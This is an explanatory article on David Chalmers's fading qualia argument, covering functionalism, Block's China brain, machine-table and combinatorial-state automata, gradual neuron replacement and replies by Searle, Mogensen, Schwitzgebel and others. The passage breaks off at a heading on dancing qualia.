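# Fading and dancing qualia: how fine a functional organization must be to fix experience

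## Experience, functional organization and grain

Fading qualia and dancing qualia are two thought experiments about replacing a brain's neurons, a few at a time, with silicon chips that do the same work. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), used them to argue that the person's conscious experience would not change during the replacement. He inferred that experience depends on how a system's parts interact, whatever they are made of. This conclusion applies only to systems whose organization matches in enough detail, and philosophers can disagree about how much is enough. One can describe a brain neuron by neuron, as a few large interacting regions, or merely as something that turns stimuli into responses.

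Experience in this debate means what it is like for a system to be in a state, such as seeing red or having a throbbing headache. Philosophers call the felt qualities of such states *qualia*. It is widely accepted that qualia depend lawfully on physical processes, but much less clear which physical properties the laws involve. Some philosophers have suggested the biochemistry of neurons, and others quantum-mechanical effects. Chalmers proposes *functional organization*, roughly the pattern of cause and effect among a system's components, which a silicon system could in principle share with a brain.

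### Functionalism and Block's nation

Functionalism holds that the role a mental state plays in the system that has it determines what type of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, the stimulation of certain nerve fibres may play this role. A Martian with silicon insides would also be in pain if some silicon state played it. Behaviourists had tried to explain mental states as dispositions to respond to stimuli. Functionalists also count the relations between mental states, so on their view two creatures could respond in the same way to every stimulus and still have different mental states.

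An early version of functionalism borrowed its idea of a role from computing. Ned Block's 1978 paper *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates it with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and has two internal states, S1 and S2. In S1, a dime yields a Coke, and a nickel yields nothing but moves the machine to S2. In S2, a nickel yields a Coke, a dime yields a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. These rules make up the *machine table*. They do not specify the nature of S1 and S2, so cogs, relays or anything else could realize them. According to the simplest machine functionalism, a person also has a machine table, though a vastly longer one, and each type of mental state is one of the states in it.

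Block's objection starts from a body that looks human and has a group of little men in its head. Lights show them which sensory signals are arriving, buttons drive the motor neurons, and a card on a bulletin board bears a letter for the current state. Each man has one task, such as pressing button 191 and changing the card to M if light 17 comes on when the card reads G. Together the men carry out a table of such rules that describes an actual person. In the famous version, the billion inhabitants of China do these tasks and serve as the artificial body's brain for an hour. They are connected by two-way radios, and satellites visible from the whole country display the letter.

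Block doubted that there would be anything it is like to be this system. If it has no experience, then a system can have the functional organization of a conscious person without experiencing anything. This is the *absent qualia* objection to functionalism. John Searle raised the same doubt about a system built from water pipes or wind machines.

In Block's nation, the citizens carry out entries in a machine table, and the state of the whole "brain" is a single letter in the sky. Nothing in the nation corresponds to a neuron or any other part of the person it simulates, although many retellings have each citizen imitate one neuron. Block discussed a version in which a billion little men each simulate a neuron, but only in an endnote, as an intermediate case on which intuition "seems to founder". His doubt is thus firmest about a system that matches a person only at the level of a machine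 table, and much less clear about one that copies the brain's organization cell by cell.

Chalmers replied that it seems just as counterintuitive that a mass of 10¹¹ neurons should give rise to experience, yet it does. Block had anticipated this comparison, arguing that people know they have both brains and qualia, which gives them overwhelming reason to set aside any doubt about brains, but they have no such knowledge about nations. He added that the simulation's winces and screams are poor evidence of pain, since someone designed it to produce them as a person does. These points remove reasons for crediting the nation with experience but give no reason to think it has none. Chalmers described the debate as a stand-off in which each side appeals to its own intuitions.

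Sydney Shoemaker and Terence Horgan, among others, raised a related objection, known as *inverted qualia*. They argued that a system might draw every colour distinction that an ordinary person draws, yet experience red things as that person experiences blue things. If the objection succeeds, the right organization may be enough for some sort of experience but does not determine which sort. Human colour vision may not allow a clean swap because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the space of human colour experience has asymmetries, and colours differ in their relations to emotions and other mental states. That reply does not apply to creatures whose colour space is perfectly symmetrical, and such creatures seem possible.

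### Logical possibility and the actual laws of nature

Both objections depend largely on what "possible" means. A situation is logically possible if its description involves no contradiction. It is empirically possible (philosophers also say naturally or nomologically possible) if it could occur under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers concedes that absent and inverted qualia are at least intelligible, and that someone might turn this into an argument for their logical possibility. Their logical possibility would be enough to refute the stronger versions of functionalism, such as the view that qualia are identical to functional properties, because if two properties are identical, there is no possible situation in which something has one without the other.

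Chalmers defends the claim that, as a law of nature, experience accompanies a certain functional organization wherever it occurs. This could be true even if the organization could logically exist without experience. Similarly, a world without relativity is intelligible, but that is no evidence against Einstein. Many people think a physical replica of a conscious person could logically lack experience, yet they still expect every actual replica to be conscious.

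Block and Chalmers are therefore partly addressing different claims. Block considers the objection that the nation would run too slowly to hold a conversation, and falls back on the reply that a faster system is at least metaphysically possible, which is all his argument requires. That is enough against someone who identifies pain with a machine-table state. But to refute the claim that a law of nature links organization to experience, a critic has to show that the nation would lack experience if it were built in this world. The thought experiment supports this only with an intuition, and intuitions about unfamiliar physical systems have often been wrong.

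### The principle of organizational invariance

Chalmers's proposed law is the *principle of organizational invariance*. For any system that has conscious experiences, any other system with "the same functional organization at a fine enough grain" has qualitatively identical experiences. To specify a functional organization, Chalmers explains, one gives

- a number of abstract components;
- for each component, a number of possible states;
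- rules of dependency, which fix how the next state of each component depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the previous component states.

The specification does not restrict what the components are. A physical system realizes the organization if one can divide the system into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, so that the parts affect one another exactly as the rules require.

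Two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time in question, because a person's sleeping twin may have the same components and follow the same rules without sharing the waking person's experiences. Chalmers calls systems *functional isomorphs* if they have the same functional organization and are in corresponding states. In a case of absent qualia, a conscious system would have an isomorph with no experience, and in a case of inverted qualia, the isomorph's experiences would differ in kind.

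A single brain has many functional organizations. It realizes one with two components, the hemispheres, if suitable interdependent states of each are chosen, and another with billions of components, its cells. Both descriptions are true of the same brain at the same time, but they differ in *grain*, which is how finely they divide the system into components and the components into states. To *coarse-grain* a description is to treat many distinct states or components as one, as in moving from the cellular description to the hemispheric one.

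The principle that functional organization fixes experience is stronger when the organization is coarser, because more systems share a coarser organization. Two brains that match cell for cell also match in any coarser organization formed by grouping their cells and states in the same way, but systems that match coarsely can differ in finer detail. If each hemisphere had only two relevant states, for example, a pair of linked light switches could realize the two-component organization, and nobody supposes that the switches would have a person's experiences. A philosopher who holds that a coarse organization fixes experience therefore makes a bolder claim than Chalmers, who applies the principle at the level of neurons, and an argument for his claim does not automatically support the bolder one.

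Chalmers requires a grain "fine enough to determine a system's behavioral dispositions". He thinks the neural level is probably fine enough in the brain, and that a coarser level might be too. This condition mentions only behaviour, so it is not obvious how much internal detail the grain must capture.

### Finite-state and combinatorial-state automata

Automata theory makes the talk of components and states exact. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) distinguishes two kinds of machine. One is the *finite-state automaton*, which has finite sets of inputs, internal states and outputs. For every pair of a state S and an input I, a rule of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′) gives the new state S′ and the output O′. The Coke machine is an example. Its internal states are bare labels, and Chalmers calls them "monadic" because they have no parts.

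The internal state of a *combinatorial-state automaton* is a list of component states, [S¹, S², S³, …]. Each component has a finite number of possible values and its own update rule, which may depend on the whole previous list and on the input. The squares of a Turing machine's tape and the variables in a computer program are components. Neurons are too, provided that a finite number of states per neuron captures everything about it that affects other neurons.

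A very small machine is enough to show the difference. It has two one-bit registers, x and y, an input bit u, and an output equal to the current value of x. At each step the old value of y moves into x, and y takes the value x XOR u, which is 1 if the old x and the input differ and 0 if they agree. The machine has two components, and the dependencies run from y to x and from x and u to y. If one writes the state as the pair xy, there are four possible states, and each can receive a label of its own:

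| Label | State xy | Output | Next state if u = 0 | Next state if u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00 | 0 | A (00) | B (01) |
| B | 01 | 0 | C (10) | D (11) |
| C | 10 | 1 | B (01) | A (00) |
| D | 11 | 1 | D (11) | C (10) |

If we delete the second column and the bit pairs in the last two columns, the table defines a finite-state automaton with four labeled states. For every sequence of inputs, it produces the same outputs as the two registers. Any finite combinatorial automaton can be converted to a finite-state automaton in this way, by giving each complete list of component values a label and copying the transitions. Finite combinatorial automata therefore can't compute anything more than finite-state automata can.

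An automaton is an abstract object, and a physical system *implements* it when the system's causal structure mirrors the automaton's formal structure. For a finite-state automaton, this means that one can map the system's physical states, inputs and outputs onto the formal ones so that every rule holds as a causal regularity. If the rule is (S, I) → (S′, O′), then any physical state that maps to S, together with an input that maps to I, must reliably cause a state that maps to S′ and an output that maps to O′.

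The requirement covers rules that are never used. Suppose the two-register machine starts at 00 and receives a 1 followed by endless zeros. It goes from 00 to 01, then to 10, and alternates between 01 and 10 from then on. It uses three of its eight transitions and never reaches 11. A device that went through the same sequence, but would have jammed in state 11, does not implement the automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, insists on these "strong conditionals" in reply to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that with a liberal enough mapping every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. A videotape of someone's life could reproduce the person's sequence of states, but it would lack the capacity to go on differently if the world had gone differently, a capacity Chalmers takes to be essential to a mind. Block had made the same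 stipulation about the nation of China, which during its hour counts as functionally equivalent to a person because of what it would do in response to inputs it never receives.

If implementing an automaton requires a device to satisfy conditionals about states it never enters, a problem arises for theories that tie experience to implementation. Tim Maudlin asked whether blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could change or remove what the system experiences now. For example, someone might wedge a mechanism that would operate only in state 11, during a run that never enters that state. Nothing that happens on the run would be different, but the device would no longer implement the automaton, so these theories must allow that its experience may differ too. Maudlin found this implausible and concluded that computation is not the basis of the mind. Chalmers acknowledges that the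 argument needs a full treatment, but maintains that such conditionals are part of computational organization.

### What a single label leaves out

To implement a combinatorial automaton, a physical system must also divide into separate parts, one for each component, and the causal relations among the parts must follow the component rules. An automaton with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ complete states and at least as many conditionals to satisfy. Chalmers concludes that extremely few physical systems could satisfy them.

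The requirement of separate parts keeps the two kinds of automaton distinct. A wheel with four stops, A to D, and a motor that turns it according to the table implements the four-label automaton. If we define x as 1 when the wheel stands at C or D, and y as 1 when it stands at B or D, both update rules of the two-register automaton also hold. But x and y are not held in separate parts of the wheel. An engineer could cut the line from y to x in the two-register device and leave the line from x to y intact, but the wheel has no such lines. Chalmers uses the same method to prove the general result that if components may be arbitrary groupings of whole states, whatever implements the flattened automaton also implements the combinatorial one. To prevent this, he requires each component to have its own physical region, but he admits that this may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory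 moves the value of one variable from place to place.

Chalmers is dissatisfied with single labels for the same reason. A brain works through the interaction of billions of parts, and a description that names only its total state omits that interaction. For example, one automaton outputs zero whatever its input, while another receives a number, laboriously tests whether it is prime, and outputs zero either way. The two behave identically at every step. If each state is a single label, the simple machine also implements the prime-tester under a suitable mapping, once it is given a record of its past inputs and a dial that stays where one sets it. Yet one would expect few devices that implement the first automaton to implement the second. Combinatorial automata rule out such easy implementations among all systems that could physically exist, though Chalmers found that some astronomically large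 systems would still qualify.

Chalmers holds that a combinatorial description captures exactly what organizational invariance is about. It specifies a division into parts, a set of states for each part and a pattern of interaction, and these three things define a functional organization.

Critics have questioned whether the formalism is fit for this role. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argued that combinatorial-state automata are not a model of computation in the usual sense, because they do not represent algorithms clearly and are too powerful. A component's rule may be any function of the whole previous state, so a rule can multiply two enormous numbers in a single step without representing the procedure a real multiplier follows. If the list of components may be infinite and the rules are unrestricted, the automaton can even "compute" functions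 that no Turing machine can compute. Brown also argued that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations, very similar to those Chalmers had introduced the formalism to avoid.

Chalmers answered Brown and other commentators in *The Varieties of Computation*, a reply in the same journal. The papers under discussion already contain a response to part of the criticism. Chalmers holds that the infinite case must be restricted so that the components and rules do not encode infinite information, and that the finite case is enough for any practical purpose. He also proposes translating Turing machines, cellular automata and programs into combinatorial form, which preserves their step-by-step structure. Brown's point about single-step computation is harder to dismiss when the question is grain. Someone can describe a brain as a combinatorial automaton with two huge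 components and very complicated rules, or as one with billions of simple components, and both descriptions are legitimate. The formalism can describe an organization at any grain, but it gives no reason to choose one grain over another.

Chalmers also shows that the choice of grain can turn functionalism back into behaviourism, the view it was supposed to improve on. Suppose that a system implements two automata, each sufficient to produce its behaviour, and that the more elaborate one implements the simpler. One might hold that the system's cognitive properties come from the simpler automaton, and that the extra structure is an irrelevant detail of construction. But by a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton that also has that behaviour. Any two systems that behave alike in all circumstances would then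 have the same cognitive properties.

Chalmers saw two ways out. One could reject the premise that extra structure is irrelevant, or reject single-label automata as the basis of cognition, and he offers the combinatorial automaton as their replacement. But someone who accepts the premise can apply it again, and say that the division into components is also extra structure wherever a description without it would predict the same behaviour. The theorem does not settle this disagreement, because it concerns only which machines behave alike. Applied to experience, the premise would make the states needed to predict a system's outputs sufficient for everything the system feels. The wiring between x and y, or between one neuron and the next, would matter only through its effect on those outputs. The question is whether a description containing only those states still determines what the system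 experiences.

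## Gradual replacement and the fading qualia argument

Philosophers had imagined swapping brain cells for chips well before Chalmers used the idea to defend organizational invariance. In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn wrote a commentary on an article by John Searle, who had argued that running the right program cannot by itself give a machine understanding. Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually replacing Searle's own brain cells, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn suggested, Searle would keep talking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Steven Savitt returned to the idea in 1982, in the same dispute with Searle, and Tom Cuda used it in 1985 against "neural chauvinism", the view that only neurons can support a mind. While Pylyshyn was concerned with meaning, Chalmers asks what the person would experience during the replacement,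 and his argument depends on the intermediate systems, in which only some of the cells have been replaced.

### From the person to Robot

If absent qualia are empirically possible, there could be a system with exactly the functional organization of a conscious person but no experience, because its parts are silicon chips. Chalmers calls this system Robot and casts himself as the person. He is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by shouting fans and watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot receives the same inputs and exclaims about the uniforms in the same words, but it experiences nothing.

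We can imagine a series of systems between the two. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. Transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that would have reached the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes what the neuron would have done, and effectors convert the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. The neighbouring neurons receive the same inputs as before, so the rest of the brain behaves the same way. In the next system, chips replace two adjacent neurons and exchange digital signals directly, so they need no transducers between them. The silicon regions grow in this way, with biochemistry only at their edges, until no biochemistry is left. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, also matter to the processing, chips replace them too.

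Chalmers presents the argument in prose, but its steps are these:

1. Robot is a functional isomorph of a conscious person but has no experience.
2. A series of systems leads from the person to Robot. Neighbouring systems differ by about one neuron, and every system in the series is a functional isomorph of the person.
3. Somewhere in the series, either vivid experience gives way to none in a single step (*suddenly disappearing qualia*), or experience weakens over many steps before it ends (*fading qualia*).
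4. Vivid experience does not vanish in a single step.
5. If experience fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it experiences.
6. No rational conscious system with unimpaired faculties is so badly wrong.
7. Therefore Robot is conscious after all.

Chalmers adopts the opening assumption in order to refute it, and he uses silicon as an example of any non-organizational difference. He does not regard the result as a proof, because someone can always keep the assumption by accepting one of its odd consequences. He aims to show how implausible that would be.

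### Whether chips could do a neuron's job

The series exists only if a chip can reproduce every effect a neuron has on other cells. Engineers might never build such a chip, perhaps because it would be too bulky to fit. Chalmers replies that no known law of nature forbids it and that a technical obstacle would not affect the principle. Gradual replacement is surely possible between some pairs of systems, and it would be arbitrary if experience followed organization only in those systems.

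A deeper worry is that neurons' behavior might be uncomputable, so that no chip could reproduce it. A silicon isomorph of a brain would then be impossible, and the principle, which concerns only isomorphs, would not apply to silicon.

Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, thinks the obstacle is probably real. He follows Rosa Cao, Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith in arguing that neurons depend on many low-level mechanisms, such as the diffusion of nitric oxide, that nothing could copy without copying the chemistry. Chalmers's chips already have effectors that release chemicals, but the more of a cell's chemistry a replacement has to reproduce, the less it resembles a silicon chip. If the critics are right, the principle of organizational invariance could still be true, but it would give no reason to expect experience in a computer.

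### Sudden disappearance

Suppose that at one stage the person still experiences all the noise and colour of the game, and at the next has no experience at all. An experimenter could then switch all of the person's experience on and off by swapping a single neuron and its chip back and forth. The laws that connect brains with experience would contain a brute jump, unlike any known fundamental law. It would also be arbitrary whether the jump came with half of the neurons left or a quarter. If the replacement proceeded inside each neuron, exchanging a few molecules would end all experience.

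The blinking may be less strange than it sounds. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that some researchers think ordinary experience comes in discrete frames with gaps between them. Nobody would notice the gaps, because no one is there during them. This does not answer the objection that the laws would contain an arbitrary jump.

In 2024 Sebastián and Martínez tried to show that experience could end abruptly without any such jump. In their model, as Mogensen describes it, H measures the vividness of a person's experience and changes over time according to the equation

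Ḣ = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here Ḣ is the rate at which H changes, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values. Vividness stays constant when the right-hand side equals zero, which happens at H = 0 and, if L ≥ −1/4, also where H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2. For example, if L is −0.24, experience can remain stable at a vividness of about 0.77. If losing a few more neurons lowers L to −0.26, the only stable vividness is zero, and experience fades away.

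The equation is smooth, yet a small change in L determines whether experience survives. But H passes through every value between 0.77 and zero as it falls, so for a time the person has faint experience while functioning normally, which is a case of fading. Chalmers had anticipated comparisons with nonlinear dynamics and gave much the same answer. Mogensen adds that Sebastián and Martínez offer no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation of this kind.

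### Joe's mistake

If experience fades, a system about halfway along the series still has some. Chalmers calls this system Joe. Joe perhaps sees tepid pink where the original person sees bright red, hears a crowd's roar as a distant rumble, and feels a headache as the mildest twinge. Many shades that the original person experiences as different are the same in Joe's experience. Some losses of this sort must come before experience ends, because otherwise it would disappear suddenly rather than fade.

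Joe is a functional isomorph of the person, so he says what the person says. He exclaims about the brilliant uniforms, claims to see subtly different reds and may complain about the noise. He also believes what he says, at least if a person's judgments depend on how their cognitive system functions. He is therefore wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, and no amount of reflection would correct his errors.

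Chalmers finds this very hard to believe of a fully rational person. In familiar cases, conscious beings with the necessary concepts can form reasonable judgments about their experience unless something distracts them or impairs their reason. When someone falls asleep, their experience fades, but their functioning changes too, and drowsy people do not usually believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Dogs have less rich colour experience than humans, but they are also worse at telling colours apart. Joe's experience, by contrast, would fade while all his abilities stayed the same.

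The claim that rational beings are not so badly mistaken is an empirical generalization, and Chalmers allows that a being like Joe may be logically possible. The generalization covers only conscious beings, so Robot's false reports don't contradict it, because in a sense there is nobody in Robot to be wrong.

Searle had described the middle of the series differently in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In his version, the patient's experience shrinks as the silicon spreads, and the patient knows it. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears himself say, with no control over his voice, that he sees a red object. His beliefs about his experience are true, but they don't affect his behaviour.

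Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce those beliefs. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they helped to support the thought that this was a nice basketball game, and Searle would hardly say that the chips produce the panic. Unless beliefs are independent of the brain, a new belief requires some change in processing, and the processing has not changed. Searle also suggested that the patient might become paralysed. In that case, the chips have failed to preserve the brain's organization, and the principle does not apply.

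In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Michael Pelczar accepts this conclusion but thinks that Chalmers gives it little support. He expects someone like Block to reply that silicon allows a difference in belief simply because it is inorganic. Pelczar's own defence is much bolder than Chalmers's. He argues that beliefs and other cognitive states depend only on how a brain's output cells respond to its input cells, whatever the wiring between them. If so, functional isomorphs share their beliefs, but so do many systems that are not isomorphs.

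A reader who finds that too bold can still accept a more modest argument from Chalmers's paper. If a change of material alone could turn beliefs from contentment to horror, the rules connecting beliefs with physical states would be arbitrary. This makes Searle's patient implausible, though it does not rule the patient out.

People with blindness denial (Anton syndrome) seem to make a mistake as large as Joe's, since they insist that they can see when they probably have no visual experience. Chalmers answers that their belief-forming mechanisms are damaged, and that someone with such damage may believe anything, even that he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, draws sensible inferences, converses normally and shows no sign of confabulation.

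Block disputed this contrast in 2023. According to Mogensen, Block argued that Joe does have a pathology if the processes he uses to examine his own experience go wrong about everything. Chalmers can point out that those processes work just as the original person's do. But that establishes their health only if health is a matter of functional organization, which someone who thinks that material matters to experience has no reason to grant. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers's assumptions about introspection (a person's awareness of his own experience) need a firmer basis. He would not be surprised if someone found a way to fix this, because something about Joe is so obviously odd.

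### Vague boundaries and holistic brain activity

Chalmers denies that replacing neurons one at a time makes his argument a version of the sorites paradox. In that paradox, removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, so a single grain ends up counting as a heap. This reasoning ignores the vague cases between heaps and non-heaps. Chalmers explicitly allows that experience might fade by degrees, but he rejects the intermediate cases because the subject would be mistaken about their own experience.

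Mogensen accepts that the argument is not a sorites, but he uses vagueness to avoid both sudden disappearance and fading. His response suits someone who holds a biological theory of experience, on which the vivid experience of the game is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, this pattern stays the same and is never replaced by a different one, such as a pattern for tepid pink. But it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because it is vague how much of the active matter has to be neural.

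Mogensen compares Joe's case to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold bit by bit. At some point it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of any other philosopher. In the same way, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the full, vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience in its place, such as a faded pink that he mistakes for red.

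A series of 100 stages, with twenty acceptable ways of making the word "brain" precise, shows how this avoids a sudden loss. The strictest puts the last brain at stage 41, the next at stage 42, and so on up to stage 60. On a theory of vagueness called *supervaluationism*, a statement is true if it is true on all the acceptable ways of making it precise, and false if it is true on none. Stage 41 is then definitely a brain and stage 61 definitely is not. Stage 45 is a brain on sixteen of the twenty, and stage 56 on only five, so the statement that the system is a brain becomes less true by degrees. The claim that stage 51 is a brain and stage 52 is not is true on just one of the twenty, so it is not true overall. The same goes for every other pair of neighbours. If having the experience depends on being a brain, it is not true of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the experience.

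Mogensen acknowledges that supervaluationism has an awkward feature here. There is some last brain on each of the twenty ways of making "brain" precise, so it is true that experience ends at some step, even though it is not true of any particular step that experience ends there. Epistemicists hold instead that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, one neuron marks the limit of what counts as a brain, and vivid experience ends there.

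To make a sudden end to experience acceptable, Mogensen asks us to imagine someone writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. In Joe, the physical process that carries an experience might likewise deteriorate while what the experience represents stays the same. Mogensen assumes that people ordinarily learn what their experience is like by attending to what it represents, such as the blue of the sky. Joe would then have no reason to notice a change, so his failure to notice would not be strange.

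The response also has to work whichever neurons are replaced first. Suppose surgeons start by replacing only the neurons that encode visual information. On a biological theory, one would expect Joe to keep hearing the crowd and feeling the headache but to have no visual experience. He would still insist that he could see, and the original problem would return. To rule this out, Mogensen assumes *neural holism*, the view that the activity encoding a sound is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern that integrates information from all the senses. If it is indeterminate whether the overall pattern is brain activity, then it is indeterminate whether Joe has any experience, including of sounds. So he never reaches a stage at which he definitely hears but does not see.

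Mogensen has to explain why Joe differs from an ordinary person whose visual cortex has been destroyed, who does hear without seeing. That person's brain-wide pattern differs from Joe's because it contains no visual information, and it is plainly brain activity. In Joe, the chips still contribute visual information to the whole pattern.

Mogensen considers his response's reliance on holism more vulnerable than its reliance on vagueness. An earlier version of his paper, Mogensen (2024), *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls the reliance on holism the "greatest weakness" of his response. The published version omits that phrase but gives the reason. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so an opponent who insists that experience has no borderline cases comes close to assuming that biological theories are false. An opponent can reject holism without assuming that. Block,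 for example, favours a biological theory and is sympathetic to the view that experience has separately conscious parts.

Opponents of holism may find it hard to take advantage of this. One reason to reject holism comes from theories like Victor Lamme's, on which activity confined to the visual areas at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Such activity need not be available for report, so on these theories even a healthy person could have experiences that he cannot accurately describe, which makes Joe's mistake much less strange. Chalmers himself accepts a form of holism about experience, with some caveats. Mogensen admits that there may be other grounds for rejecting holism. Geoffrey Lee, for example, has argued against it without relying on Lamme's kind of theory, although Mogensen thinks that his own weaker version of holism escapes Lee's objections.

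A defender of Chalmers could also reply that the statue example is persuasive because little depends on whether we call a half-gold statue bronze. Whether Joe is in pain does not seem to be a question of classification in the same way, and a law of nature that tied pain to the boundaries of the word "brain" would be strange. Mogensen would answer that almost every mainstream theory of consciousness, including functionalist ones, ties experience to something with vague boundaries. He also argues that evolution makes a sharp line between conscious and unconscious ancestors hard to believe. The dispute therefore depends on whether experience can have borderline cases. Chalmers thinks it cannot, but explicit arguments for that view are few and contested.

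Nick Bostrom proposed in 2006 that Joe has experience of the same quality as the original person but less of it, just as there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two are. Mogensen replies that this cannot save the claim that Robot lacks experience. If the quality stays the same to the end, Robot is conscious, and if it stays the same only until just before the end, experience disappears suddenly.

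### Whether to believe Joe

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, asks why anyone should expect Joe to be right about his experience, even if he is definitely conscious. The readers Chalmers hopes to persuade suspect that a silicon isomorph might lack experience, so they do not take Robot's word that it is conscious. If they did, they would not need the argument. But Joe has the same organization as Robot and makes the same reports, and a system slightly further along the series is even closer to Robot. These readers could extend their trust in the original person down the series, or their distrust of Robot up it. Chalmers needs them to trust the reports just where experience might be fading, but he gives them no independent reason to.

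Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe's mistake could arise. Suppose, as a deliberately crude model, that one part of the brain does the introspecting. It sends a query to the visual areas about whether an experience of red is occurring, and forms a judgment from the signal that comes back. Chips have replaced the neurons in the visual areas, and they are designed to return the same signal the neurons would have. If silicon does not support experiences of red, the introspecting part will still judge that one is occurring. Real introspection is surely messier, but in any model the chips preserve the signals on which the judgment depends, so we should expect Joe to make this mistake.

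Chalmers's best reply is that readers distrust Robot because it may have no experience at all, whereas Joe, on the hypothesis of fading, is conscious and rational. The evidence that conscious, rational beings are usually right about their experience should therefore count in favour of Joe but not Robot. However, all of that evidence comes from people with ordinary brains. Schwitzgebel compares Joe's case to that of an observer looking at a red tree through a device that turns its light green. The observer's eyes may be excellent, but he will still call the tree green, and his usual reliability is no reason to believe him.

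The reply therefore does not fully answer the objection. Schwitzgebel concedes that it would be more elegant if the person, Joe and Robot were all conscious and all correct about their experience. This gives some support to Chalmers's conclusion, but it will carry less weight with people who already suspect that the connection between function and experience is inelegant, because Joe's mistake follows naturally from their view.

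Schwitzgebel does not conclude that silicon beings lack experience. He prefers an argument about aliens, developed with Jeremy Pober, that does not depend on introspection or on exact duplicates. If many sophisticated species exist in the universe, it would be a suspicious coincidence for humans to be among the few made of the right material for experience. The argument concerns creatures that behave in sophisticated ways, however their insides are organized.

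A similar objection applies to the *chip test*, which Susan Schneider proposed in 2019 to find out whether silicon can support experience. A chip takes over the work of a small part of someone's brain, and the person checks whether any experience has gone missing. If the person reports a loss, the replacement stops. If surgeons can replace the whole brain without any reported loss, the chips pass. Schneider is willing to trust the report of a person with one small part replaced, although she would not trust a fully silicon being that claimed to be conscious.

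Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that Schneider's chip test has an "audience problem". People who already think that a silicon brain would be conscious do not need the test. Sceptics do, but their doubts about the final system also apply to subjects whose brains have been only partly replaced. Sceptics who think that introspection can go wrong have no assurance that it would be reliable with chips in place. If they instead think that genuine introspection is always right, they must wonder whether these subjects are introspecting or producing the same words by some other process. Replacing the brain gradually does not help, since people can fall into an error more easily through small changes than through a sudden one.

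For exact isomorphs, the test is even less informative. Each chip sends the signals that the original cells would have sent, so the subject is bound to report that nothing has changed, whether or not anything has. Schneider had less exact replacements in mind. She thinks chips will not match brains at the finest scale, so a chip might disturb the processing enough for the subject to notice. Udell and Schwitzgebel see a more modest use for the procedure in such cases. A replacement brain might produce all the right behaviour but be organized very differently inside, for example by sending signals in only one direction where a brain has loops. Fitting the chips one part at a time could expose this difference in organization, but one would still need a theory to work out what it implied about experience.

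### What follows if the argument succeeds

If the argument succeeds, every functional isomorph of a conscious system is conscious, as a matter of natural law. The reasoning does not depend on silicon. Tiny homunculi, or people of normal size connected to the body by radio, could replace the neurons one by one. The homunculi could then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of the state of each component, until a single one did all the work. Chalmers accepts that such a system would have experiences if it preserved the causal organization, even if most of that organization consisted of marks on paper. The experiences would not belong to the homunculus, which only helps carry out the causal process.

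The fading qualia argument implies that a nation in which each citizen does the work of one neuron would be conscious. It does not settle whether the nation of China in Block's famous version would be, because no part of that nation corresponds to a neuron. That nation is therefore not an isomorph of a person at the grain the argument uses, and no series of one-neuron replacements leads to it. Whether a single device could replace a large group of neurons, so long as it sent the same signals to the rest of the brain, is a separate question.

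In 2008 Pelczar had raised another doubt about the scope of such arguments. He held that they show at most that experience stays the same between stages of one being's life that share an organization, which leaves open whether two different beings with the same organization have the same experience. The fading argument can largely avoid this difficulty because its series can consist of separate systems, each with its own history. Joe's mistake at a single moment is implausible whether or not he remembers being anyone else. Even if one person lives through the whole series, he ends as a physical copy of Robot. If he is still conscious, Robot must be too, unless experience depends on a system's past in a way that leaves no trace in its present structure. Pelczar now gets from one being to another by assuming that physically identical brains have identical experiences.

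The argument puts some limits on Robot's experiences, but it does not show that they are of the same kind as the person's. If Robot had far fewer distinctions in its experience than it reported, or only a twinge where it complained of a headache, it would be as badly wrong as Joe. So its experience must have roughly the structure and intensity that it reports. But suppose that red gradually turned into blue along the series, while every difference between shades remained. The systems in the middle would still be right when they said that two colours looked different or that a colour was vivid. None of them would make Joe's mistake, so the argument gives no reason to deny that Robot sees blue where the person sees red.

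## Switching circuits and the dancing qualia argument

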